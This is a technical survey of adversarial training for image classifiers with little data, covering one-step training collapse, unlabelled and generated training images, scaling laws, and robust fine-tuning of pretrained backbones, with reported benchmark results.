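The networks differ in size, so early stopping does not explain the whole jump from 44% to 53%. After 2020, the best result on the leaderboard rose by less than one point. The much higher scores all come from models that used additional images, real or synthetic.

A defender with 1,500 images has 3% as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. Training a large network from random weights on so few images is likely to give far less than 58%, and few defenders would do it if they could start from a pretrained model. The training loop, early stopping and weight averaging apply to either starting point.

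### Collapse after one-step training

Training with one-step FGSM takes only two passes per image instead of eleven, but it can fail suddenly. The model's accuracy against FGSM becomes almost perfect while its accuracy against PGD falls towards zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which is distinct from robust overfitting.

A network trained on FGSM examples can still fail against PGD because FGSM always moves the full distance allowed, so it tests only a few of the points within the perturbation budget. The network can learn to classify only those points correctly and remain wrong between them, where PGD will find the errors. Mądry and colleagues saw this with large budgets. With small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD, and one-step training can work.

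Rice and colleagues give a simple way to tell the two failures apart, which is to run PGD on a batch of training images. After a one-step collapse, accuracy on the attacked images is very low, because the model has learned to resist only a weaker attack. In robust overfitting, accuracy on the attacked training images is high, and the problem appears only on new images.

A smaller step can prevent the collapse. In long training runs at a budget of 8/255, Rice and colleagues found that training with a random start followed by one step collapsed when the step was 10/255 but not when it was 7/255. The model trained with the smaller step still overfitted, and its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% at the end of training. Ten-step training on the same type of network peaked at 53.3%.

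You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, review many other remedies. Some methods vary the step size, some choose better starting points, for example by reusing each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and others add a penalty that keeps the gradient similar across the budget. You and Lee's own method replaces the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound:

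L(f(x)) + (f(x′) − f(x)) · ∇L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f gives the raw class scores and the gradient is with respect to those scores. The bound grows quickly when an attack changes the scores, so minimising it smooths the loss surface. They report that it makes several one-step methods more robust.

These methods matter most for large datasets. On 1,500 images, ten-step training usually takes little enough compute to be practical, so a defender can use it and avoid the risk of collapse.

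### Why clean accuracy falls

The best CIFAR-10 model trained without extra images is almost nine percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary model, and researchers disagree about why.

One explanation is limited model capacity. A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary because it has to keep a whole region around each image on the right side. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the main problem for a model with tens of millions of parameters and 1,500 training images.

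A second explanation is that a complicated boundary takes more data to learn, so the model generalises worse on clean images too. RobustBench offers some support. Its top entry, which used 300 million extra synthetic images and a very large network, has 93.68% clean accuracy, only about one percentage point below the ordinary model. If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy from making a model robust is not fixed, and it will be largest for defenders with scarce data.

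Wang and colleagues argue that part of the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. They identified the training images that a network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack of only 0.8/255. When they reduced the training perturbation for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead made the model much less robust. Full-strength attacks on borderline images therefore seem mostly to add noise to training.

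Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on borderline images. It also attacks two augmented versions of each image and trains the model so that its output for a blend of the attacked versions matches the blend of its outputs for the unattacked ones. On a ResNet-18, the method improved clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points over plain adversarial training. On a larger network, the gains were 0.05 and 0.8 points. The method slightly reduces the accuracy lost in exchange for robustness, but most of the nine-point gap remains.

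### Changes and classes left unprotected

A model may have little protection against changes it was not trained on, even larger ones of the same kind. When Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that budget. A defender who expects rotated or unusually lit images therefore has to include those changes in the training attack.

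A model with high overall robust accuracy can also have hardly any protection on one class. The objective averages the loss over all training images, so common classes have more influence on training. Suppose a factory has 1,400 images of sound parts and 100 of defective ones. A model that resists every attack on the sound parts and none on the defective ones has a robust accuracy of 93%, yet an attacker can get any defective part accepted. Sampling the rare class more often during training may help, but with only 100 images it also makes the model memorise them faster.

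### Tests on smaller datasets

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on three collections of medical images. They used seven PGD steps in training and 20 in testing, and trained five models per method.

| Images | Number | Effect of adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 6,432 | Best robust accuracy against strong attacks, no loss of clean accuracy |
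| Mammograms | 9,173 | At most 5 points more robust than ordinary training at most budgets |
| Lung ultrasound frames | 3,119 | Best robust accuracy, but lower clean accuracy |

The X-ray result shows that adversarial training on a few thousand images does not always reduce clean accuracy. The mammogram result is harder to interpret because the training attack may have been too weak to teach the model much. The training budget was 0.15, while even the ordinary model stayed above 50% accuracy until the test budget reached 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that high-resolution images are harder to attack. They did not use AutoAttack, so all their robust accuracies may be too high.

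The ultrasound frames come from only 195 videos, so they are far from independent. Two of the other training methods overfitted so badly on this dataset that the researchers left them out of the results.

Models with plain adversarial training performed poorly when the researchers changed the contrast of the images, as a different scanner might. Adding augmented copies of the images to the training data, along with a penalty for differing predictions on the clean, augmented and attacked versions, made the models more resistant to contrast changes. But on X-rays, this method also lowered accuracy under strong attacks by 3 to 5 points.

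Attacked examples can also act as ordinary data augmentation. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, trained a network to distinguish simulated Higgs boson events from background, and cut its training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000. They attacked the training events once, added the successful attacks to the training set and trained a new network from scratch. On clean test events, the AUROC rose by about one percentage point on average, and it rose in all ten runs. (The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random Higgs event above a random background event.)

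The gain is small but consistent. However, the network had only 42,163 parameters, and it was compared with a network trained without augmentation, so adding randomly altered copies might have helped as much. Bechtle and colleagues also warn that adding attacked examples can reduce performance on clean inputs when a model already has enough data.

### Settings to try first

The settings below mostly come from experiments with 50,000 images, so with 1,500 they are only starting points.

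| Setting | First try | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | PGD with one random start and ten steps of a quarter of the budget | Matches Rice and colleagues' setting at 8/255 and avoids one-step collapse |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on attacked images, then TRADES with β from 1 to 6 | Gives a baseline before adding a setting to tune |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips, plus realistic changes such as contrast | Plain adversarial training does not cover those changes |
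| Learning rate | Constant, then a single cut to a tenth | Smoother schedules gave Rice and colleagues worse best checkpoints |
| Weight averaging | A window of two or three epochs | Gained about three points on CIFAR-10 |
| Checkpoints | Save one per epoch and choose by robust accuracy on validation images | Clean accuracy does not reveal robust overfitting |

Epoch counts from larger datasets do not carry over directly. With batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates on CIFAR-10 and 12 on 1,500 images. Smaller batches give more updates per epoch. Decisions about when to cut the learning rate and when to stop should be based on the validation curve, which will be noisy with 200 validation images. An eight-point decline should be visible, but a two-point difference between neighbouring checkpoints is probably chance, so averaging the curve over about five epochs before choosing is safer.

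Several problems show up early enough to save a wasted run:

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy rises on training images and falls on validation images | Robust overfitting | Go back to the best checkpoint |
| On training images, accuracy is high under FGSM and near zero under PGD | One-step collapse | Use more steps or a smaller step |
| The model gives every image the same class | Budget too large or network too small | Start with a small budget and raise it gradually |
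| The attack barely raises the training loss, even in the first epochs | Weak or faulty attack | Check the step size and the scale of the pixel values |
| Robust accuracy is about the same as for an undefended model | Training budget too small | Raise it to the budget in the threat model |
| One class has almost no robust accuracy | Too few examples, or too little weight on them | Draw that class more often, and collect more examples if possible |

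## Adding unlabelled and synthetic data

All CIFAR-10 models above about 58% robust accuracy on RobustBench were trained with additional images, either unlabelled real photographs or synthetic images. Both could help a defender with few labels, but most of the evidence comes from researchers who had far more images than such a defender has.

### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that learning to give the same answer everywhere within the budget should not require labels. Labels are needed to get the answer right in the first place, and a fairly small number may be enough for that. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

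1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without attacks.
2. Let this classifier label the unlabelled images. Its answers are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets together.

The first classifier only labels images that nobody has attacked, so it doesn't need to be robust, and ordinary training suits it better because it gives higher clean accuracy. For step 3, Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss with β = 6 and filled half of every batch with labelled images. Adversarial training is essential in this step. When they used ordinary training with the same extra images, they got 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

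They also proved that the method works in Schmidt and colleagues' two-class Gaussian model. With pseudo-labels ỹ in place of the true labels y, the averaging method's estimate of the class centre θ becomes

w = (average of ỹᵢyᵢ) · θ + (average of ỹᵢ · noiseᵢ).

The product ỹᵢyᵢ is +1 for a correct pseudo-label and −1 for a wrong one. If 80% are correct, the first term is (0.8 − 0.2) · θ = 0.6θ. This vector is shorter than θ but points the same way, and only the direction of w affects a linear classifier's answers. The noise mostly averages out as the number of inputs grows. (It does not vanish completely, because the pseudo-labels depend on it, but in high dimensions the remainder is too small to matter.)

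The learner therefore needs only enough labels for reasonable clean accuracy, and the additional inputs that robustness requires can all be unlabelled. In the earlier example with 3,072 values per input, one labelled input is enough to produce pseudo-labels that are 99% correct. Five unlabelled inputs will then all get the right label about 95% of the time, and when they do, they are as useful as the five labelled inputs otherwise needed for 99% robust accuracy.

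### What 500,000 extra photographs achieved

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. For SVHN, the house-number dataset, they removed the labels from 531,000 images to compare pseudo-labels with real ones. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
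| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: 50,000 labelled (TRADES) | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10: the same plus 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN: 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN: the same plus 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN: the same plus 531,000 with real labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, real labels added only 0.4 points over pseudo-labels. The CIFAR-10 gain also persisted under AutoAttack, a stronger test, with RobustBench listing robust accuracy of 59.53% for the self-trained model and 53.08% for TRADES. Carmon and colleagues saw no robust overfitting with the extra images, although training with the same settings overfitted badly without them.

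They then hid most of CIFAR-10's labels. With 8,000 labels and the rest of the images unlabelled, robust accuracy was higher than for the model trained on 50,000 labelled images. With 2,000 labels, it was about two points lower. This is encouraging for a hospital with 2,000 labelled scans and a large archive. However, Carmon and colleagues had chosen their 500,000 images with a filter trained on all 50,000 labels, and the hospital could not build as good a filter.

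The archive also has to be large. With 100,000 unlabelled images, the gain was about half as big. With 40,000, the model did worse than one trained without extra images, though Carmon and colleagues suspect this was because they hadn't adjusted the training settings.

### Replacing photographs with generated images

Later work replaced the photographs with the output of diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The fairest way to compare the two sources is to hold the network fixed. RobustBench has four results for the same large network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

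| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Models trained with the first generated images matched those trained with real photographs on robust accuracy but not on clean accuracy. Models trained with the 2023 images did better than those trained with photographs on both. The training methods also changed between 2020 and 2023, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the generator.

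Generated images help even though these generators learned only from CIFAR-10's own training set, probably because a classifier can memorise 50,000 images but not a stream of millions of plausible variations on them. Many attribute the improvement since 2021 to the quality of the images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that this is the main factor and note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

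Huang and colleagues also used a diffusion model without generating images from it. During adversarial training, they encouraged the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. With only CIFAR-10's original images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. The diffusion model had again learned from all 50,000 training images.

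### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to predict how much this approach could gain from more images, larger networks and more computation. Generated images, the loss function and network size had the most influence on robust accuracy. But in their fit, robust accuracy rises only with the 0.01 power of computation, so ten times as much computation would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%.

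Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, added image quality to the analysis. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of seven quality levels. Their measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and theirs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. One of their formulas for the loss can be written as

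loss = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^v / D^β + E(1 + FID)^u,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. Neither affects the third, which depends only on image quality. With images of FID 1.76, the loss levels off at 0.56 however large the network and dataset become. With perfect images, it would level off at 0.48. An unlimited supply of mediocre images therefore cannot match good ones.

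The analysis also showed how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and the dataset. The two should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, but with the worst images most of the extra computation should go into the network, since more bad images add little. A network with 79 million parameters, trained according to these rules, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% with the same training computation. The largest network in the study used 300 million generated images and reached 73.71%.

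A defender cannot use the formula to predict results on a small dataset, because the smallest training set used to fit it had 5 million images, a hundred times as many as CIFAR-10.

### Why the predicted limit is about 90%

According to the formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips, compared with a little over 10^21 operations for their best model. This makes scaling alone look impractical, although an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain and a better training method would change it.

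To find out where the remaining 10% comes from, three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best model got wrong. Assuming the people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because, after the attack, they no longer clearly showed the object in their label. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

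The study had only three participants, all from the same team, and the match between 90.46% and the formula may be partly luck. Still, the invalid images are hard to dismiss. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, a model that calls it a dog has not made an error. A budget of 8/255 is evidently too large for some 32 by 32 images. Before settling on a budget, a defender should show a few dozen attacked images to someone who knows the subject and ask whether the labels still fit.

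### The current record

The 73.71% model still tops RobustBench, but *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in its detailed table), with 95.76% clean accuracy. The model is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. It has 302 million parameters and was trained for 10,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, far fewer than Bartoldson and colleagues used.

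Newer work has not clearly beaten this result. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result in 2026 is 72.03%. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) reported a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best, with about 35% of the training computation. Its system adds random noise to every input and then filters it, so its scores are not directly comparable. On a small network, the system's robust accuracy was 67.24% under standard AutoAttack but 62.36% when the attack averaged over the noise. The record for models without randomness appears to be 74.97%.

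### What happens with 500 or 5,000 images

The CIFAR-10 generators were all trained on 50,000 images from the target distribution. None of these experiments tested adversarial training with images from a generator trained on only 500 or 5,000 examples. A diffusion model trained from scratch on 500 images would probably produce near-copies of them, which would add little to ordinary crops and flips. The outcome with 5,000 images is harder to predict.

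A more promising option is to adapt a generator already trained on a huge general collection. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) does this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, using 16 or 32 labelled medical images per class. It trains a small set of additional weights, leaves the original ones unchanged, and generates 500 images per class. The method also needs a validation set to steer the generator, so it uses more real data than the 16 or 32 images per class. The tests covered clean and noisy images but no attacks.

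Generated images are also less likely to replace real ones in this situation. On CIFAR-10, they almost can. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training and measured robust accuracy under 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

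Leaving out the real images lowered the result by only 0.2 points, presumably because the generator had already learned most of the useful information in them. *MMDiff* (2026) reports a different result for a task with less real data, in which a model marks the objects in an image. Training on 10,000 generated examples gave a score of 72.7%, against 79.3% for 1,000 real ones. Training on generated examples first and then on real ones worked best. This experiment did not involve attacks either, but it suggests that a defender with 1,500 real images should use generated ones as a supplement.

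Robustness is easier to improve when images are plentiful and only labels are scarce, even if some of the images are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their unlabelled set with random pictures, few of which showed any of the ten classes. The gain was nearly as large as with the original set when 80% of the images were relevant, still noticeable at 50%, and negligible with only random pictures. Irrelevant inputs do more harm in the Gaussian model, where the learner needs four times as many inputs in total if half of them are irrelevant.

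Images from another source can also cause errors even when they are relevant. A classifier trained on images from one hospital's scanner may mislabel chest X-rays from a second hospital. If the second hospital treats sicker patients, the new model may also learn to associate that hospital's scanner with disease.

### The damage from wrong labels

In the Gaussian model, wrong pseudo-labels shrink the useful part of the estimate, and more inputs can make up for it. If a share q of the pseudo-labels is correct, the number of inputs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(2q − 1)²:

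| Correct pseudo-labels | Unlabelled inputs needed, relative to perfect labels |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 6.3 times |
| 60% | 25 times |

Wrong pseudo-labels do more harm in real networks, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar images, and those mistakes do not average out. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, kept 4,000 of CIFAR-10's labels and varied the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the other images. Better pseudo-labels raised both clean and robust accuracy. Poor ones did more harm as the number of unlabelled images grew. The researchers trained two networks to correct each other's pseudo-labels, which worked better than robust self-training in their tests. A defender could also start from a strong pretrained classifier in step 1,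 since that classifier only has to label clean images.

Pseudo-labelling is especially risky for rare classes. Suppose a factory has 10,000 unlabelled images, of which 100 show defects, and its classifier correctly labels 95% of both sound and defective parts. It will find 95 of the defects but also label 495 sound parts as defective. Only 16% of the images labelled "defective" will show a defect, even though 95% of all the pseudo-labels are correct.

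Generated images can have wrong labels too. A class-conditional generator creates an image to match a given label, so errors in its training labels carry over into its output. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), generated CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images matched their labels much less often as the share of wrong training labels rose, while FID stayed fairly stable. A good FID is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

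### Checking extra data before use

A defender can find most of these problems before paying for a full training run:

1. Set aside the real validation and test images first. Neither the pseudo-labelling classifier nor the generator should train on them, or the final scores will be too high.
2. Remove near-duplicates of the test images from the extra data. Carmon and colleagues discarded every candidate within a fixed distance of a CIFAR-10 test image, which left about 66 million of 79 million. Generated images need a comparison with the training images as well, to reveal a generator that merely copies.
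3. Check about 100 random images from each predicted class by hand, and count both irrelevant images and wrong labels. If 90 of 100 are right, the true figure is probably between 84% and 96%.
4. Filter out irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class, "none of these", and kept the 50,000 most confident images for each real class. Many of their "frogs" and "deer" were still something else, so step 3 is worth repeating after filtering.
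5. For generated images, train an ordinary classifier on them alone and test it on real validation images. If it does much worse than a classifier trained on the real images, the generator has missed something important.
6. Run short adversarial training with no extra data, with some, and with all of it, using the same number of updates each time. Compare robust accuracy on the same real validation images, class by class.

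The ratio of labelled to extra images also needs adjusting when labelled images are scarce. Carmon and colleagues put 128 labelled images into each batch for 39,000 updates, so each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images appeared about 100 times. With 1,500 labelled images, the same recipe would show each one more than 3,300 times, and the model would memorise them. Keeping to 100 appearances would mean about four labelled images in a batch of 256, so the result would depend almost entirely on the quality of the extra data. A defender should try several ratios between these extremes and choose the one with the best validation results.

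Extra images also lengthen training. Adding 100,000 images to 1,500 makes each epoch about 68 times as long. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, shorten training by selecting images near the boundary between classes, along with some farther from it to prevent overfitting to the boundary. On SVHN, a tenth of the generated images gave about the same robust accuracy as the full set, in about a quarter of the training time. Pseudo-labels are most likely to be wrong on images near the boundary, so those are the ones to label first if a specialist has time for only a few hundred more.

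## Starting from a pretrained model

Defenders with little data usually download a backbone, a network that has learned general visual features from a large dataset such as ImageNet. They replace its last layer with one for their own classes, then fine-tune the network on their images.

A defender first chooses a pretrained backbone. Nearly all public backbones are standard, but a few are robust, meaning their developers trained them adversarially on ImageNet. The defender can then train all the weights, only the last layer, or a small set of extra weights added to a frozen backbone. Fine-tuning can use clean images, or it can be adversarial, which is called robust fine-tuning.

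Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2019 that pretraining can improve robustness. In 2020, Salman and colleagues found that adversarial pretraining can also improve clean accuracy on later tasks. Later studies compared the combinations.

### Which weights to train

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests most of these combinations on Swin, a vision transformer with 80 to 90 million parameters. The table shows results on Caltech256, which has 14,649 training images of everyday objects in 257 classes. The robust backbone was trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

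| Backbone | Weights trained | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | All | Robust | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| Standard | Last layer | Robust | 25.9% | 0.6% |
| Robust | All | Ordinary | 87.9% | 0.2% |
| Robust | Last layer | Ordinary | 85.0% | 47.1% |
| Robust | All | Robust | 77.4% | 49.1% |
| Robust | Last layer | Robust | 81.8% | 54.5% |
| Robust | Last layer, then all | Robust | 83.8% | 55.4% |

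With a standard backbone, training only the last layer on attacked images adds almost no robustness, because the attack has already changed the features that this layer receives. Methods that train a small set of extra weights also did badly. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen layers, ended with 0.3% clean accuracy on Caltech256, though it reached 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has far more images per class.

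With a robust backbone, ordinary training of only the last layer takes the least compute and still keeps 47.1% robust accuracy, without any adversarial images. Ordinary training of all the weights gives the best clean accuracy in the table but destroys nearly all of the robustness.

Training only the last layer works if the backbone's features suit the new task. On CIFAR-10, whose small, blurry images look little like ImageNet photographs, robust training of the last layer gave 37.3% robust accuracy, while robust training of all the weights gave 59.1%. As a test that needs no attacks, Hua and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the robust backbone on clean images twice, once training only the last layer and once training all the weights. If the clean accuracies are about the same, robust training of the last layer will probably do at least as well as robust training of all the weights. The correlation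 behind this rule was 0.90 across five datasets, but many of the data points reused the same trained models, which weakens the evidence.

The last row of the table shows the paper's method, which first trains only the last layer on attacked images, then all the weights. A new last layer starts with random weights, which cause large early updates that can damage the robust features in earlier layers. Across the five datasets, the method raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0%. On Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds, training only the last layer reached 73.5%, and training all the weights afterward left this unchanged.

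That figure is for a perturbation budget of 4/255, the one used in pretraining. At 8/255, the accuracy of the Dogs model with only a new last layer fell to 30.9%, and methods that also adapted the backbone reached up to 38.4%. The accuracy measured with ten-step PGD for the model with only a new last layer was 45.5%, almost 15 points too high, so the robust accuracies in the table are probably too high as well. A defender who relies on inherited robustness should check which budget the backbone's developers used.

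### Why standard backbones often fail to learn the task

Many useful backbones have no robust version. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) examined six standard backbones: a vision transformer (ViT), Swin, the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt trained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. They fine-tuned all the weights on five datasets, using plain adversarial training for 50 epochs.

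The results were often very poor. On Aircraft, which has 100 similar-looking aircraft variants, none of the six backbones exceeded 8.4% clean accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points.

The training curves suggest that this happens because the model starts learning the task late. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on validation images rises from the first epoch. In fine-tuning with attacks of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Cars (196 car models) and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The attack disrupts the pretrained features before the new last layer has learned to use them. By the time the model starts learning the task, much of the training is over and the learning rate has dropped. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9), but Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether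 the delay is the only cause.

Their remedy is to teach the task first and introduce the attack gradually. If ε is the target budget, the budget in epoch t is

- 0 before epoch T₁,
- ε · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) from T₁ to T₂,
- ε from T₂ onwards.

The experiments used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, the model trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, on attacks of 1.6/255 in epoch 22, and on attacks at the full budget for the last 13 epochs. The table compares this schedule with a fixed budget for the vision transformer. Each cell gives the fixed-budget result first, then the result with the schedule.

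| Dataset | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 6.4% → 58.6% | 2.8% → 13.2% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | about 5,400 | 42.8% → 73.4% | 15.1% → 23.6% |
| Cars | 6,922 | 12.7% → 73.4% | 4.9% → 19.1% |
| Dogs | 10,800 | 56.4% → 70.7% | 20.0% → 15.7% |
| Caltech256 | 14,649 | 68.1% → 78.7% | 41.6% → 41.7% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, but it lowered robust accuracy in nine of them. Four of the nine were on Dogs, where every backbone except the two CLIP models lost between 2.6 and 5.3 points. The model could already learn these tasks with the fixed budget, so there was less room for improvement, and the schedule leaves fewer epochs at full strength. At 8/255, where the fixed budget failed more often, the schedule raised robust accuracy in 27 of 30 cases. Many of the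 resulting models were still weak, such as the vision transformer on Aircraft, whose robust accuracy went from 2.0% to 6.7%.

Ngnawé and colleagues also report "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to the target. It improved in every case, including on Dogs. This measure suits settings where perturbation size varies at random. But an attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to use less, so robust accuracy at that budget is the safer figure for choosing a defence.

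The comparison is otherwise fairly convincing. The researchers tuned the learning rate for the fixed budget and reused it for the schedule, which if anything favours the fixed budget. Most results come from a ten-step attack, but in the four cases they checked with AutoAttack, the scheduled models scored only 0.6 to 1.2 points lower.

The timing of the increase matters a lot. The table shows Swin on Cars with a target of 4/255:

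| Full-strength attacks begin | Increase begins | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 0 | No increase | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 12 | No increase, sudden switch | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 5 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 37 | Epoch 12 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Epoch 50 | Epoch 0 | 82.3% | 40.3% |

Switching suddenly from clean images to full-strength attacks erased what the model had learned. Increasing attack strength earlier and more steeply than in the standard schedule raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. A defender should therefore compare two or three schedules on validation images.

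### Whether a robust backbone is still worth finding

The schedule narrows the gap between standard and robust backbones, but usually does not close it. The table compares three versions of ConvNeXt at 4/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. The standard and CLIP versions used the schedule, and the robust version used a fixed budget.

| Dataset | Standard | CLIP | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
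| Aircraft | 78.4% / 38.0% | 81.7% / 50.7% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Caltech256 | 89.4% / 61.5% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 85.2% / 67.1% |
| Cars | 88.9% / 57.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

On Aircraft, the robust backbone matches the standard one in clean accuracy and has 24 points higher robust accuracy. On Cars, the CLIP version beats both. The training procedure was evidently at least part of the reason Hua and colleagues, who used fixed-budget training, concluded that CLIP models were a poor starting point.

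*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reaches a more favourable conclusion about standard backbones. It compares 40 backbones, all trained at 4/255, on six datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images. After 50 epochs of training all the weights, a standard ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet) ranked first, and the best robust backbone ranked ninth. Robust backbones took the top three places only when training was limited to five epochs or to the last layer.

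The two studies measured different things. The *Guide* ranks models by their performance on clean images, images with everyday damage such as blur, and three types of attack, two of which the models had not trained against. The top-ranked backbone may therefore not be the hardest to fool at 4/255. The winning model also used the TRADES loss, which includes a term for clean images. That term may let a model start learning the task immediately, which would avoid the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues saw with plain adversarial training, but neither study tested this.

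Some of the *Guide*'s results are encouraging for small datasets. On Land Use, a set of satellite images in 21 classes with only 1,428 images for training, the best model exceeded 80% accuracy on clean images and under every type of attack and damage. The ranking of backbones after robust training of just the last layer roughly predicted their ranking after full robust fine-tuning, especially with TRADES. A defender can therefore save computation by screening a dozen backbones this way and fully training only the best few.

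### Robustness without robust fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a standard backbone on clean images without considering attacks. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with seven methods and measured its robustness to attacks repeatedly during training. On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% around update 400, while the model was still learning the classes, and then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates.

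Li and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness to features that the model learns late in training, which predict the labels well but are easy to disturb. Models tuned with LoRA or adapters, which both train small added modules, lost robustness somewhat more slowly than models with all their weights trained. Stopping early is no real defence, because even at its most robust the model failed on three-quarters of the images under an attack with a budget of only 1/255.

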